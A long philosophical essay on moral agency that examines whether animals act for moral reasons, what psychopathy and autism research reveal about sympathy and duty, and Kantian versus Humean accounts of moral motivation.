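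The objection depends on Kant's unusual view of freedom, but a supporter of the reflection condition doesn't need that view. She can say that a being that can't notice its motives can't ask whether it should act on them, and then look for evidence about which animals can notice theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, monkeys and dolphins seem to monitor their own uncertainty, but that is still far from asking whether one ought to be moved by fear.

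Beth Dixon defends a more Aristotelian reflection condition. She allows that animals have compassion in a thin, non-moral sense, but thinks moral compassion involves judging whether the feeling is properly directed, for instance whether the other deserves kindness. For example, a boy might cry because his teacher has made him return money he stole. His aunt may feel sorry for him and then decide that this is not the moment for a treat. The family dog, by contrast, may lick his face just as it would if he had fallen off his bicycle.

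Even philosophers who base morality on feeling have required something similar. Hume thought that animals share one another's feelings, but he denied that they have a sense of virtue and vice, which he thought required correcting one's feelings by taking up a general point of view. If someone is fond of a colleague who is charming to her but cruel to everyone else, she has to set aside her own position to judge his character. Adam Smith similarly held that sympathy becomes moral judgement only when we try to feel what an impartial observer would feel. The primatologist Frans de Waal, who has done much to show that apes console and help one another, is reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being because he sees little evidence that animals judge actions that do not affect them directly.

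Critics of the reflection condition say that it confuses what it takes to have moral feelings with what it takes to get them right. Practical wisdom and the impartial observer are supposed to explain the second. A bathroom scale has to be checked against a standard if we want to be sure it is accurate, but it still weighs people if nobody has checked it. On this view, the aunt's ability to correct her pity makes it more trustworthy than the dog's, but does not show that the dog's pity is not moral.

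### Does reflection give control?

Mark Rowlands makes a more ambitious criticism in his book *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012). He thinks that the reflection condition gets its appeal from a chain of claims:

1. Someone who can scrutinise her motives can control them.
2. Because she can control them, it makes sense to say that she should act on them or should resist them.
3. Only a motive of which we can say this has any moral force.

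Rowlands illustrates the chain with two imaginary people. Myshkin, named after the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, is saddened by other people's suffering and tries to relieve it, but he never asks whether what he feels or does is right. Marlow can ask this question and answer it. One might conclude that Myshkin's feelings control him, while Marlow can choose which of his own to act on. If so, Myshkin's kindness is only something that happens to him, and the same is true of an animal's kindness.

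*Moral Animals?*, Hooley's review of the book, explains Rowlands's objection. If Myshkin is at the mercy of his motives, Marlow may be equally at the mercy of his judgements about his motives. Whatever leads him to judge them one way rather than another could be something he can't control, such as whether the room smells clean. A third layer of thought, in which he assesses those judgements, would only raise the question again. Rowlands says that people who expect a second layer to supply the control that the first lacked are crediting it with miraculous powers.

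This shows that nobody can stand outside all of his motives at once. But control over one's motives need not be complete. A father about to shout at his son for spilling milk may realise that he is really angry about work, and say nothing. Thinking about his motive changes what he does. Rowlands could reply that it was not up to the father whether this thought occurred to him or whether it moved him. That may be true, but a driver doesn't choose her eyesight either, and she still has more control over the car with her eyes open. Reflection seems to give people more control over their motives, even if it cannot give them ultimate control.

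If control comes in degrees, animals may have some of it without reflecting. Chimpanzees can hold back their impulses, and Rowlands reports that his dog Hugo sometimes restrains a desire that conflicts with concern for others. Hooley suggests that humans and many other animals share this sort of control, and that philosophers need a better account of it.

Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, discusses a dog in Chile that ran onto a busy road and dragged an injured dog out of the traffic. The rescuer was presumably afraid, which gave it a reason to stay away, and perhaps concerned, which gave it a reason to help. Schrynemakers thinks it chose between these motives without being conscious of them as reasons, much as people choose their exact path home without thinking about it. She relies on the theory of agent causation, which holds that an agent can start an action without anything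 making that action inevitable. On her view, the dog could have given up sooner, so we can say that it did as it should.

Her account makes animal morality depend on a disputed theory of free will, and the dog's concern being stronger than its fear would explain its behaviour equally well. A more modest notion of control would be enough for her purpose. If a dog regularly holds back from something it wants when getting it would hurt a companion, its concern for the companion affects how it deals with its other desires, whichever theory of free will is true.

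Rowlands replaces control with understanding. On his view, someone is a moral agent to the extent that she understands what she is doing, its likely consequences and how to evaluate them. Hooley also imagines a woman who understands all of this but is so addicted to a drug that she can hardly stop herself taking it. Most people would hesitate to hold her fully responsible, so control clearly matters to responsibility. But this does not settle whether her motives are moral. If she stole from her sister to buy the drug, her indifference to her sister would be bad even if she could not help it.

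### Emotions that track another's distress

Rowlands still has to explain how an animal's feeling could be a moral reason if the animal never judges anything to be good or bad. He begins with the idea that emotions can be mistaken. A toddler's fear of a spider is appropriate only if the spider is dangerous, so if the spider is harmless, the fear is misguided, even if the toddler has never thought "this spider is dangerous". In Rowlands's terms, the fear tracks the claim that the spider is dangerous.

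*Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon, 2024) explains how Rowlands extends this to morality. An emotion is morally laden if it is about something and is misguided unless some moral claim is true. An elephant upset by another elephant's pain need not think "this creature's distress is bad", but its emotion is misguided unless that is true. An animal is a moral subject if a reliable mechanism makes it sensitive to the good or bad features of situations, and if we can assess this sensitivity as correct or incorrect. Rowlands thinks the elephant helps for a moral reason, since the other's pain is bad and sensitivity to pain moves the elephant to help.

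A rat that opens a door to let a soaked cagemate out of the water may do so because of emotional contagion, an automatic process in which one animal's emotional state produces a similar state in another. If so, the rat's distress varies with its cagemate's and produces an urge to open the door. On Rowlands's account, the rat's distress is about its cagemate because of how this mechanism works, not because of any thought the rat has about its distress.

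Experimenters have had difficulty showing that such rats want to help their companions and not just to stop feeling upset. The tracking account seems not to require them to show this, which is a weakness, because a rat that only wanted relief would also respond reliably to its companion's distress. Similarly, a lodger who can't stand noise might find that the only way to stop the baby next door crying is to feed it. His irritation rises and falls with the baby's hunger and reliably leads him to feed it, but earplugs would satisfy him just as well. If a reason is a fact together with a goal, as Nathan Howard proposes, then the lodger responds to a morally relevant fact but has the wrong goal. Rowlands can answer that irritation is not concern, and that irritation could be appropriate even if the baby's hunger weren't bad. But then an account of animal morality also has to establish that the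 rat feels concern, which the experiments leave uncertain.

Jackdaws raise a further difficulty, because their attack is usually triggered by a captured companion but can also be triggered by black cloth or loose feathers. Suppose the attack comes with an emotion resembling anger. The emotion would seem appropriate only if something bad were happening to a companion, and it would be reliable in a place with no black cloth or loose feathers. It would then come close to meeting Rowlands's conditions. If someone scattered feathers around the colony, the birds would start attacking innocent nest-builders, and the mechanism would no longer be reliable. Since nothing about the birds would have changed, it would be strange if they had been acting for moral reasons only until the feathers arrived.

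A defender of Rowlands could reply that the emotion has to respond to the companion's trouble itself, not just to one sign of it. The sympathetic rescuer's concern does this, but no one has shown that the jackdaw's attack does. Musschenga (2015), in *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, describes a similar distinction drawn by the primatologist Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and her colleagues. When an infant screams and bystanders rush to harass its attacker, they may be responding only to the scream, without connecting the infant's distress with what the attacker did.

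This reply requires more than reliability, and it may not fit Rowlands's other views. According to Musschenga, Rowlands thinks an animal's moral responses come from unconscious processes that its beliefs cannot affect. If nothing the animal learned about a situation could change its response, the response would be more like the jackdaw's attack than Rowlands wants. He would do better to accept that what an animal learns can redirect its concern, which does not require the animal to reflect on its motives.

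### Responding to a reason and acting for one

In *Sorell vs Rowlands*, the philosopher Tom Sorell uses the example of a clam to argue that a good result isn't enough to make an act moral. The clam gets in a crab's way and so saves a smaller creature from being eaten, but nobody would call it heroic, because it can't have moved in order to save anything. Sorell later imagines a five-year-old whose scribbles happen to look like a proof in formal logic. If the child says nothing to suggest that he understands the symbols, the resemblance is no reason to say that he has proved anything.

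These examples count against inferring moral motives from good results alone, but Rowlands requires a reliable mechanism. One page of scribble that happens to be a correct proof doesn't show that the child understands logic. If he produced a correct proof every time someone gave him a new theorem, we would have to suppose that he had some grasp of logic, even if he could not explain it. In his own contribution, Rowlands agrees with Sorell that behaviour is moral only if certain kinds of reason produce it, but they disagree about whether animals ever act on such reasons.

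Sorell suggests a way to look for an animal's reasons without requiring that the animal be able to state them. A monkey that goes hungry to avoid giving another monkey a shock shows something like solidarity if it does so whichever monkey is in danger. If its response depends on who the other monkey is, or on which food it has to give up, it may have a different motive. Changing the victim isn't a sufficient test, though, since a jackdaw's reflex doesn't depend on the victim either. It would be more informative to change what the victim needs and see whether the helper does something different. De Waal describes a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo called Krom, who tried and failed to get a tyre full of water off a climbing frame. Her nephew Jakie removed it and stood it upright in front of her. He seems to have understood what she was trying to do, though a single observation can't exclude other explanations.

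Sorell also worries that evolution might explain such behaviour without any moral motive, for instance if the animals that help one another are related. But even if evolution explains why animals help, they may still act from real concern, as parents do when they help their children.

Ring argues in *The Moral Agency of Animals* that Rowlands's moral subjects respond to moral reasons but do not act for them, because acting for a reason requires the animal itself to be able to track it. A sunflower that turns towards the light responds to where the sun is, while a man who moves his chair into the sun because he is cold acts for a reason. He could have fetched a jumper instead, and he will stay where he is if he sees a cloud coming. Rowlands's rat may be more like the man than the sunflower, but the reliability of a mechanism in the rat does not show this. The rat would have to use what it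 knows about its cagemate's situation, perhaps by trying another door when the usual one is stuck.

Unlike Rowlands, Ring thinks that some animals are responsible for what they do. In her view, he confuses moral agency with moral autonomy, an ideal that only some people can aim at. She thinks that responsibility depends on an individual's abilities and the social practices it takes part in, and that some animals have practices about harming others and sharing resources.

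### Could animals be answerable for what they do?

Rowlands separates moral subjects from responsible agents. He defends the distinction with the case of two ten-year-old boys in England who abducted, tortured and killed a toddler, James Bulger, in 1993. Rowlands thinks the boys were too young to be fully responsible, but that it would be absurd to deny their motives were evil. Delon replies that the case is less clear, since a court convicted them. He adds that we may judge children's motives partly to turn them into responsible adults, which we cannot hope to do with animals.

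Delon argues that Rowlands faces a dilemma. On quality-of-will theories, people are responsible for an action if it expresses good will, ill will or indifference towards others. Good will here means being moved by what makes acts right, as Huck may have been. If animals are moved by one another's distress, as Rowlands says, they seem to show good will and so to be responsible after all. If they are not responsible, perhaps being "moved by moral reasons" amounts to less than he claims. Rowlands can't avoid the dilemma as Arpaly does, by denying that a dog can respond to moral reasons. She thinks a dog's mind cannot follow such things as respect for persons.

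Some philosophers accept that animals are responsible. Delon discusses an elephant called Grace, who tried to help the dying matriarch of another family and seemed distressed when she couldn't. Jennifer Burgis and Asia Ferrin argue that animals like her can show good will. But anyone who praises Grace for her concern needs some reason not to blame other animals for lacking it. For example, a chimpanzee called Duane wanted a female, Lola, to leave the group with him. When she repeatedly failed to understand, he beat her and threw her out of a tree, and she died of her injuries.

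Burgis would praise animals but not blame them. One argument is that blame requires the ability to have acted differently, whereas praise requires only acting for the right reasons. This may excuse a lion that has to kill to eat, but it is less clear that it excuses Duane, since chimpanzees can restrain themselves. Delon also mentions a practical reason to be careful about accusing animals. Psychologists have found that people grant less moral standing to animals they see as harmful, so talk of wicked chimpanzees or coyotes could lead people to treat them worse. That risk does not affect whether Duane did anything blameworthy.

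Delon settles on a distinction from the philosopher Gary Watson between two kinds of responsibility. An action is attributable to someone if it reflects well or badly on them. They are accountable for it if others can properly demand that they answer for it, which makes sense only if they can understand the demand. Watson himself thought neither kind applied to animals, but Delon thinks the first could. On this view, Grace's behaviour can reflect well on her and Duane's badly on him, although nobody can sensibly ask Duane to justify himself.

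This seems the best way out of the dilemma, because whether an act earns credit and whether the agent is answerable are different questions. It also leaves a place for the reflection condition, which matters more to whether an agent is answerable than to whether its motives are good. Musschenga argues that we hold people responsible for what they do out of habit because they are able to intervene deliberately. A man who always parks across his neighbour's drive may do so absent-mindedly, but if she complains, he can think about it and stop. Animals can interrupt their habits too, but Musschenga argues that they cannot do so deliberately.

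Animals might still be answerable to one another. Ferrin points out that some seem to feel resentment and gratitude towards members of their own species. Dorna Behdadi argues that dogs hold one another responsible when they play, because they share expectations, protest at breaches and acknowledge them. If Behdadi is right, a dog that bites too hard has broken a rule that both dogs accept.

### Social norms and mere regularities

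It is difficult to tell whether animals have rules, because a behaviour can be common in a group without being a social norm. Members of a group follow a norm at least partly because of how others would react if they did not. When it rains, nearly everyone in a street may run for shelter, but no rule requires it and nobody would mind if one person stayed out. People who push into a queue at a bus stop, however, can expect complaints.

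Musschenga adapts the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's criteria for when a regularity in behaviour is due to a rule: people criticise those who depart from it, generally accept the departure as a good reason for the criticism, and regard the rule as binding. Animals can't discuss reasons, so Musschenga drops the second criterion. They can show disapproval without words, but an angry reaction isn't always a response to a broken rule. In one experiment, capuchin monkeys that received cucumber for a task while their partners received grapes became less willing to take part, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. They may have objected to the inequality, or they may have been disappointed because they expected something better, regardless of what their partners got.

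For this reason, many researchers look for third-party punishment, in which an animal punishes behaviour that did not harm it. A monkey that retaliates when another steals its food may only want the food back. If an uninvolved monkey punishes the thief, that is harder to explain as a personal grievance. Some philosophers and scientists think social norms cannot exist without third-party punishment, while others think only that nothing else is good enough evidence of such norms.

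Cleaner wrasses may be the clearest example of third-party punishment in animals. These fish eat parasites off larger "client" fish, but they prefer the clients' protective mucus, and eating it harms the clients. When a female cleaner takes mucus, a male may chase her aggressively, although she hasn't bitten him. But he could lose a meal if the client swims off, so he may be protecting his own interests rather than enforcing a rule about how to treat clients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the overall evidence for third-party punishment in animals as mixed at best.

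Captive chimpanzees looked longer at videos of chimpanzees killing an infant than at videos of adults fighting or of a group hunting monkeys. Wild chimpanzees also let infants do things that they would not tolerate from older animals. These findings could mean that chimpanzees have a norm against harming infants. However, the longer looking shows that they find infanticide striking, not that they disapprove of it, since people also stare at car crashes without thinking that anyone has broken a rule.

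Evan Westra, Kristin Andrews and their colleagues think it is a mistake to emphasise punishment by third parties. People vary between cultures in how much they punish on behalf of others, and may do it less readily than laboratory games suggest. Musschenga makes a similar point with the example of a stranger who climbs over a garden fence while the owner is talking to neighbours. Only the owner shouts, but the neighbours approve and would shout if it were their fence, so they all share the norm. Westra and colleagues propose a broader test called social maintenance, under which a pattern of behaviour is a norm if group members keep to it because others reward conformity or penalise departures. The rewards can include company, higher status or help with learning.

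Two examples from primates show how hard it is to apply this test. Researchers trained groups of wild vervet monkeys to prefer either blue or pink corn. Young vervets picked up their group's preference, but those that later moved to a group with the opposite preference changed to the local colour, although they could have eaten either. They might have been conforming to a norm. Or they might have assumed that the locals knew which food was good, as a tourist might choose a restaurant full of local people. Nothing in the result suggests that other vervets treated the newcomers better for switching.

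The evidence from chimpanzees is a little closer to what the test requires. The females in one zoo group habitually walked with their arms crossed, which made walking less efficient. Of two females who joined the group, one soon adopted the habit and the other did not. Some time later, the one who had adopted it seemed better integrated. The others may have accepted her because she walked as they did, but with only two animals we cannot tell. She may have been more sociable to begin with, and so more likely both to copy the others and to make friends.

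Defining norms by social maintenance also means counting some unlikely cases as norms. Mormon crickets march in swarms and penalise those that stop by eating them. Westra and colleagues are willing to call this a norm because they think norms can rest on anything from very simple dispositions to explicit rules. That usage is reasonable for studying how groups work, but it means we can infer little from a group's norms about whether its members think they ought to follow them. Andrews suggests that an animal may have a simple sense of "ought" if it learns its group's ways of doing things and then feels bad when another member departs from them. Crickets presumably have no such feelings, but it is a serious possibility that chimpanzees do.

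Musschenga draws on the philosopher Peter Railton for a stricter idea of following a norm. A person guided by a norm notices when she has failed to follow it, feels ashamed or guilty, and makes an effort to follow it even if nobody would penalise her and nothing else depends on it. Researchers could look for this effort in animals. A chimpanzee that is gentle with infants in front of the group may be avoiding trouble, and one that is gentle in private may simply be fond of them. Better evidence of effort would be a chimpanzee that disliked a particular infant but, when alone with it, still let the infant keep the food that the group's habits allowed it to keep.

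## What do psychopathy and autism show about the sources of moral conduct?

If a chimpanzee disliked an infant but still let it keep its food, something other than fondness would be holding the chimpanzee back. In people, it is hard to tell what sympathy and the sense of duty each contribute to moral conduct, because most adults have both and often act on both at once. Someone who had only one might show what the missing one normally does.

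Philosophers became interested in psychopathy, a set of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt, because what psychopaths lack may reveal what moral agency normally requires, as Kennett (2002) explains in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*. The usual answer is that it requires empathy. But psychologists had also described autism as a lack of empathy, and many autistic people are plainly conscientious. Autism is a developmental condition that makes ordinary social communication harder. Kennett concluded that moral agency must depend on something other than empathy. Later research has cast doubt on whether autistic people lack empathy, which weakens her argument, though her conclusion may still be true.

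### Blair's violence inhibitor

Lorenz described how ravens avoid pecking one another's eyes, and many social animals break off an attack when their opponent signals submission. Drawing on this kind of restraint, the psychologist James Blair suggested in 1993 that people have a similar mechanism, which suppresses aggression when they see signs of distress. *The Psychopath*, a book review in Metapsychology, describes this mechanism as innate and common to many mammals.

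Blair thought that this simple reaction helps produce moral judgement. Suppose a small girl pushes a boy, and his crying makes her stop and feel uncomfortable. After this happens a few times, the thought of pushing someone makes her uncomfortable, and she comes to regard pushing as bad whether or not a teacher forbids it. Talking in class makes nobody cry, so she learns only that it is against the rules. Her first reaction is innate, perhaps even a fixed response, but it leads her to judge a kind of act. A child without this reaction could learn both rules without ever feeling a difference between them.

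Psychologists distinguish between moral and conventional rules. Blair reports that healthy children make this distinction from the age of 39 months, and that people make it across cultures. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, describes the usual test, which is to ask whether an act would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. Young children generally say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher permitted it, but that pulling someone's hair would still be wrong.

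Blair predicted that psychopathic people would fail to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. In 1995, he published a comparison of ten psychopathic offenders with ten other offenders, all patients in British secure hospitals. He told them short stories about children who broke moral or conventional rules, and asked whether each act was acceptable, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher had allowed it. Only the non-psychopathic offenders distinguished the two kinds of rule. The psychopathic offenders were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

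As predicted, the psychopathic offenders tended to treat all the acts alike, but they did so by saying that every act was wrong, even if the teacher allowed it. If hitting a child felt no worse to them than talking in class, one would expect them to leave both to the teacher. Blair suggested that the offenders wanted to show how well they had learned the rules, perhaps because they hoped for release. That is plausible, but it means that their answers may reflect the impression they wanted to make more than what they understood. This explains the finding about victims less well, because mentioning the victim would have been an obvious way to make a good impression. Still, with ten men in each group, a few unusual individuals could have had a large effect on the results.

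### Larger studies, smaller differences

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 imprisoned offenders how many of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of any rule and asked them to pick them out, which removed the incentive to condemn everything. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy helped to explain their performance. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

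Their conclusion is suitably cautious, because a test can be too easy to reveal a deficit. A man who knows that half the acts belong in one category can get most of them right by picking the ones that would cause the most trouble. Levy also points out that offenders who scored high on the emotional component of psychopathy, which includes shallow feelings and a lack of remorse, did worse. This component matters most to Blair's theory, and a total score can hide its effect.

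Other evidence about that component suggests the opposite. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, mention an unpublished study of 29 violent offenders in which those with the greatest emotional deficits appealed to advanced moral reasons more often than the others did.

Marshall and colleagues combined results from 27 samples totalling 4,376 participants. Some had faced dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Others had ranked reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save one's wife. The correlation between psychopathy and atypical moral judgement was 0.14, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.22. If that estimate is right, differences in psychopathy account for about 2 percent of the differences in people's answers. The correlation was 0.16 for the dilemmas and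 a statistically non-significant 0.10 for the reasoning tests. The average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even the small overall figure may be too high.

These numbers count strongly against the popular idea that psychopathic people have no grasp of morality, but the tests measure that grasp poorly. In the dilemmas, participants counted as atypical if they would push one man off a footbridge to save five others, though many utilitarians would give the same answer out of concern for the five. The analysis also did not include Blair's test of moral and conventional rules. In a separate analysis of questionnaires about which concerns matter morally, people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm, with a correlation of -0.26. This was the strongest correlation with any particular moral concern, though Marshall and colleagues caution that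 it was not significantly stronger than the others.

More specific questions have produced clearer differences. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), 102 students were asked whether sacrificing someone in each dilemma was acceptable and whether they would do it. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would, but no more likely to say that it was acceptable. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found that psychopathic traits affected judgements about frightening others much more than judgements about injuring them. This fits Blair's theory quite well, because someone can learn from a list that punching people is wrong, but has to take another person's fear seriously to see what is wrong with a quiet threat.

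Most of this later research used students or members of the public who answered personality questionnaires. A student who admits to being callous may have little in common with the men in Blair's hospitals. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) also reports that different components of psychopathy predict opposite moral decisions. Two people with the same total score may therefore have different minds, and averaging their results could hide a real deficit in one of them.

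### Knowing the rules without being moved by them

People often summarise this evidence by saying that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Marshall and colleagues quote an older version from two psychologists, who wrote in 1962 that psychopaths "know the words, but not the music".

A psychopathic man who can say which acts are wrong may know morality only as other people's rules. A visitor to a village could learn in the same way that its people think it wrong to whistle indoors, and could predict who will complain, without thinking that he ought not to whistle. Or the psychopath may really believe that robbing his neighbour is wrong, and do it anyway because the belief does not move him. Some philosophers think this second case is impossible, because anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must feel at least a slight pull towards doing it. Their opponents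 consider the psychopath a counterexample. A psychopath's ability to sort acts into right and wrong does not settle the argument, since the visitor could sort acts by the village's rules too.

*Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment that came closer to separating these possibilities. Some American online workers rated whether they personally found the acts in a set of dilemmas acceptable, and others rated whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits differ from others only in what they think society's standards are, their traits should have been related to both kinds of answer in the same way. The results suggested that they differ both in what they think society accepts and in what they accept themselves.

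Knowing which acts people count as wrong is therefore not enough for moral conduct. But a man who knows the rules and does not care about them lacks both sympathy and a sense of duty, so we cannot tell from his bad behaviour which he needed more.

It is also unclear whether a psychopath is answerable for what he does. United States law normally holds psychopathic offenders responsible. Levy had argued earlier that they should not be, because they lack the moral knowledge that responsibility requires. Marshall and colleagues think their results raise doubts about such proposals. The results do raise doubts if the required knowledge is of which acts are wrong. But if responsibility requires being able to see another person's suffering as a reason, the tests did not measure that ability.

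### Kennett's argument for Kant

Autism seemed to offer the case that psychopathy could not, in which a person has a sense of duty but little empathy. Kennett's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Psychopathic people and autistic people both have impaired empathy.
2. Psychopathic people are typically indifferent to morality, but many autistic people are not.
3. So impaired empathy does not, by itself, explain indifference to morality.
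4. Conscientious autistic people have a concern to act on reasons, which psychopathic people lack.
5. So this concern, rather than empathy, is the core moral motive.

Suppose a man keeps teasing a colleague without noticing that she minds. When she tells him, he is horrified and stops at once, because he thinks it is wrong to hurt people and can't see why his amusement should count for more than her feelings. On Kennett's view, he is guided by a reason he accepts, even though he did not pick up what she felt. The psychopath seems careless about all reasons. He often neglects not only other people's interests but also his own future, which a lack of empathy would not explain. Do Not Let Us Be Confused (2010), a philosophy blog, quotes Kennett on the "sense of duty" of the autistic writer Jim Sinclair, which she contrasts with the psychopath's indifference.

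If the first premise were true, the third step would be reasonable. The last two steps are stronger claims. People can follow moral rules out of habit, a desire for approval or a liking for order, so Kennett has to show that none of these explains the conduct she has in mind.

The philosopher Victoria McGeer took up this point on behalf of the sentimentalists, who base morality on feeling. She argued that compassion is only one of the feelings behind moral life, and that another, a strong desire for order, may motivate some autistic people. A handout from Autscape, a conference by and for autistic people, quotes her suggestion, by way of the philosopher David Shoemaker, that what matters to them may be "their need to abide by whatever rules they have been taught". If so, their moral conduct still comes from feeling, which is consistent with Hume's general approach.

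The handout then rightly questions this description, since someone who likes rules can also care about what the rules are for. Suppose a woman has learned never to interrupt a meeting, and then sees a colleague about to drink from a bottle of cleaning fluid. She would stay silent if she cared only about keeping the rule, but almost anyone who loves rules would shout. One would have to know how a particular person, autistic or not, behaves in such cases before saying that she merely needs to obey.

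McGeer's reply also weakens Kant's position less than it seems to, because Kant too relied on a natural moral feeling. If the thought that an act would be wrong prompts the feeling that moves someone, Kantians and their critics can both cite that person as an example of their view.

Another reply uses Blair's own research. In 1996, he reported that autistic children distinguished moral from conventional rules, including children who had difficulty with tests of what other people believe. His theory can explain this, because a person can be upset by a crying child without working out what the child is thinking. If the relevant innate mechanism responds to visible distress, someone who finds other minds puzzling might still learn, through feeling, that hurting people is wrong. The result therefore fits a Humean view at least as well as a Kantian one.

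De Vignemont and Frith (2007), in *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, ask whether autism challenges Hume at all. They distinguish an egocentric stance, in which I consider how other people relate to me, from an allocentric one, in which I consider how they relate to one another, independently of me. Someone may struggle to tell whether a friend is annoyed with her, yet see clearly that one colleague is treating another unfairly. Her difficulty with the friend does not show that she has no feeling for the mistreated colleague.

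### Reading distress and caring about it

Much of the trouble comes from the word "empathy", which can mean working out what others think and feel (cognitive empathy) or sharing their feelings (affective empathy). Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) sets out an argument that goes further than Kennett's: autistic people have an empathy deficit, moral agency requires empathy, and so autistic people have deficient moral agency. The first premise concerns cognitive empathy, but the second comes from a tradition going back to Hume, who was mainly interested in affective empathy. The argument fails if a person can find others hard to read and still be affected by their distress.

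Many autistic people fit that description. *Dissociation between cognitive and affective empathy in youth with Asperger Syndrome* compared 38 young people who had Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis that clinicians now include under autism, with others of similar age, sex and IQ. The young people with Asperger syndrome scored lower on cognitive empathy, without a matching difference in affective empathy. *Individuals with high levels of autistic traits* compared 84 people who had many autistic traits with 78 who had few. On one questionnaire, the average scores for cognitive empathy were 52.7 and 59.8, while those for affective empathy were almost the same, at 34.3 and 34.9. On another, the two groups did not differ significantly in emotional concern for others, which is close to what sympathy means here. (These participants were not selected because they had a diagnosis of autism, so their results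 may not apply to everyone who has one.)

Some studies find that autistic people have lower affective empathy as well as lower cognitive empathy. In *Empathy and Autism*, autistic people reported lower cognitive empathy than non-autistic people, by about 1.08 standard deviations. They were also less likely to share others' negative emotions, by 0.51 standard deviations, and their positive emotions, by 1.03. In *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism*, Kimmig and colleagues (2024) had 67 autistic and non-autistic people respond to others' emotions, and found lower affective and cognitive responses in the autistic group. Reviews that pool many studies tend to find some average difference in affective empathy, usually smaller than the difference in cognitive empathy.

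Even with an average gap of 0.51 standard deviations, around three in ten autistic people would score above the non-autistic average. *Empathy and Autism* also found that affective empathy varied more among autistic people than among others, so some may be exceptionally responsive to other people's feelings. Part of the gap may also have other causes. In the study of autistic traits, the difference in taking others' perspectives disappeared once the researchers controlled for depression, or for difficulty in identifying one's own emotions.

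Scores for affective empathy are an imperfect measure of concern. A person who misses the signs that her friend is sad will not feel sad with him, but she may cancel her plans as soon as he tells her. She may also want to help him without feeling sad herself. Non-autistic people also misread autistic people, mistaking an unusual expression or tone of voice for coldness, but these mistakes don't show that non-autistic people lack concern for others.

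So Kennett's first premise is too broad. Autistic people cannot serve as examples of people who do right without sympathy, because many have plenty of it. The man in her teasing example was horrified to learn that he had upset his colleague, and his horror looks as much like sympathy as like reverence for reason.

### Why these groups cannot settle the question

To test whether moral conduct requires sympathy, researchers would need to find conscientious people who really lack it, whatever their diagnosis. Such people may exist. If a woman who feels nothing for strangers regularly helps them because she thinks she should, she does not need sympathy for each act, and Kant's grieving philanthropist would have a real counterpart.

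Even she would not refute Hume, whose circularity argument allows for particular people who act from duty alone. She may also have felt sympathy as a child and learned from it what hurts people. If Blair is right, her sense of duty would then have come from a feeling that no longer moves her. Only someone who had never felt sympathy could show that it isn't needed to learn right from wrong, and it would be hard to establish that anyone had never felt it.

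Studies of psychopathy are no better at isolating the effects of missing sympathy. The checklist that researchers use with offenders counts impulsiveness, irresponsibility and past crimes as well as callousness. Someone can therefore get a high score partly because he has behaved badly, so his behaviour is not independent evidence of what callousness does. A man may steal because he feels nothing for the owner, cannot resist, or does not think far enough ahead. Prison samples also leave out callous people who have kept within the law.

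Those people would be more informative. Suppose a surgeon has no sympathy for her patients, but has good self-control and has never hurt anyone. If only the fear of losing her licence restrains her, she resembles Kant's shopkeeper. But if she stays up all night to correct a mistake nobody else would have discovered, because she thinks she owes it to the patient, she is much closer to the dutiful rescuer than to the men in Blair's study.

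## Which goes wrong more easily, feeling or duty?

A surgeon who cares nothing for her patients but feels bound to correct her mistakes may deserve a lot of credit, but a patient about to have an operation would be more interested in how often she corrects them. Kant thought that motives other than duty usually lead people wrong, but how reliable a motive is seems to be largely a question of fact. The evidence consists of some notorious historical cases, a few experiments, and what people who did right have said about their reasons. Deciding what counts as going wrong still requires judgement, but the clearest cases, such as genocide, leave little room for dispute.

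### Men who overrode their pity

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett contrasts Huck, whose sympathy overrode his bad principles, with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, whose bad principles overrode his sympathy. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler said that most of them knew what it was to see a hundred or a thousand corpses lying side by side, and he praised them for going through with it and having "remained decent fellows". He wanted his men neither to become heartless nor to have nervous breakdowns. When his physician protested at the suffering he was planning, Himmler agreed that there would be a lot of it and called it a great burden for him to bear. Himmler had nausea and stomach convulsions, which the physician attributed to a divided mind.

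We can doubt how much sympathy Himmler had. In the same speech, he said that if ten thousand Russian women collapsed while digging an anti-tank ditch, he cared only whether the ditch got finished. His principles also owed a lot to feeling, since they expressed a fierce attachment to people of his own "blood". But Bennett's point doesn't depend on Himmler alone. He suggests that some of the churchmen who had heretics tortured must have pitied them but gone ahead because they thought it right.

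Himmler's speech also shows how a principle can stop people from learning from their feelings. A man who feels sick at the sight of corpses has a reason to ask whether he should be killing people. Himmler told his men that enduring this sickness made their work glorious. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, went further and held that the saints in heaven will see the torments of the damned and feel no pity, because they will know that pity would not be fitting. Bennett considers this morality even worse than Himmler's, though Edwards tormented nobody. If someone trains himself to feel only what his principles approve of, his feelings can no longer give him a reason to doubt those principles.

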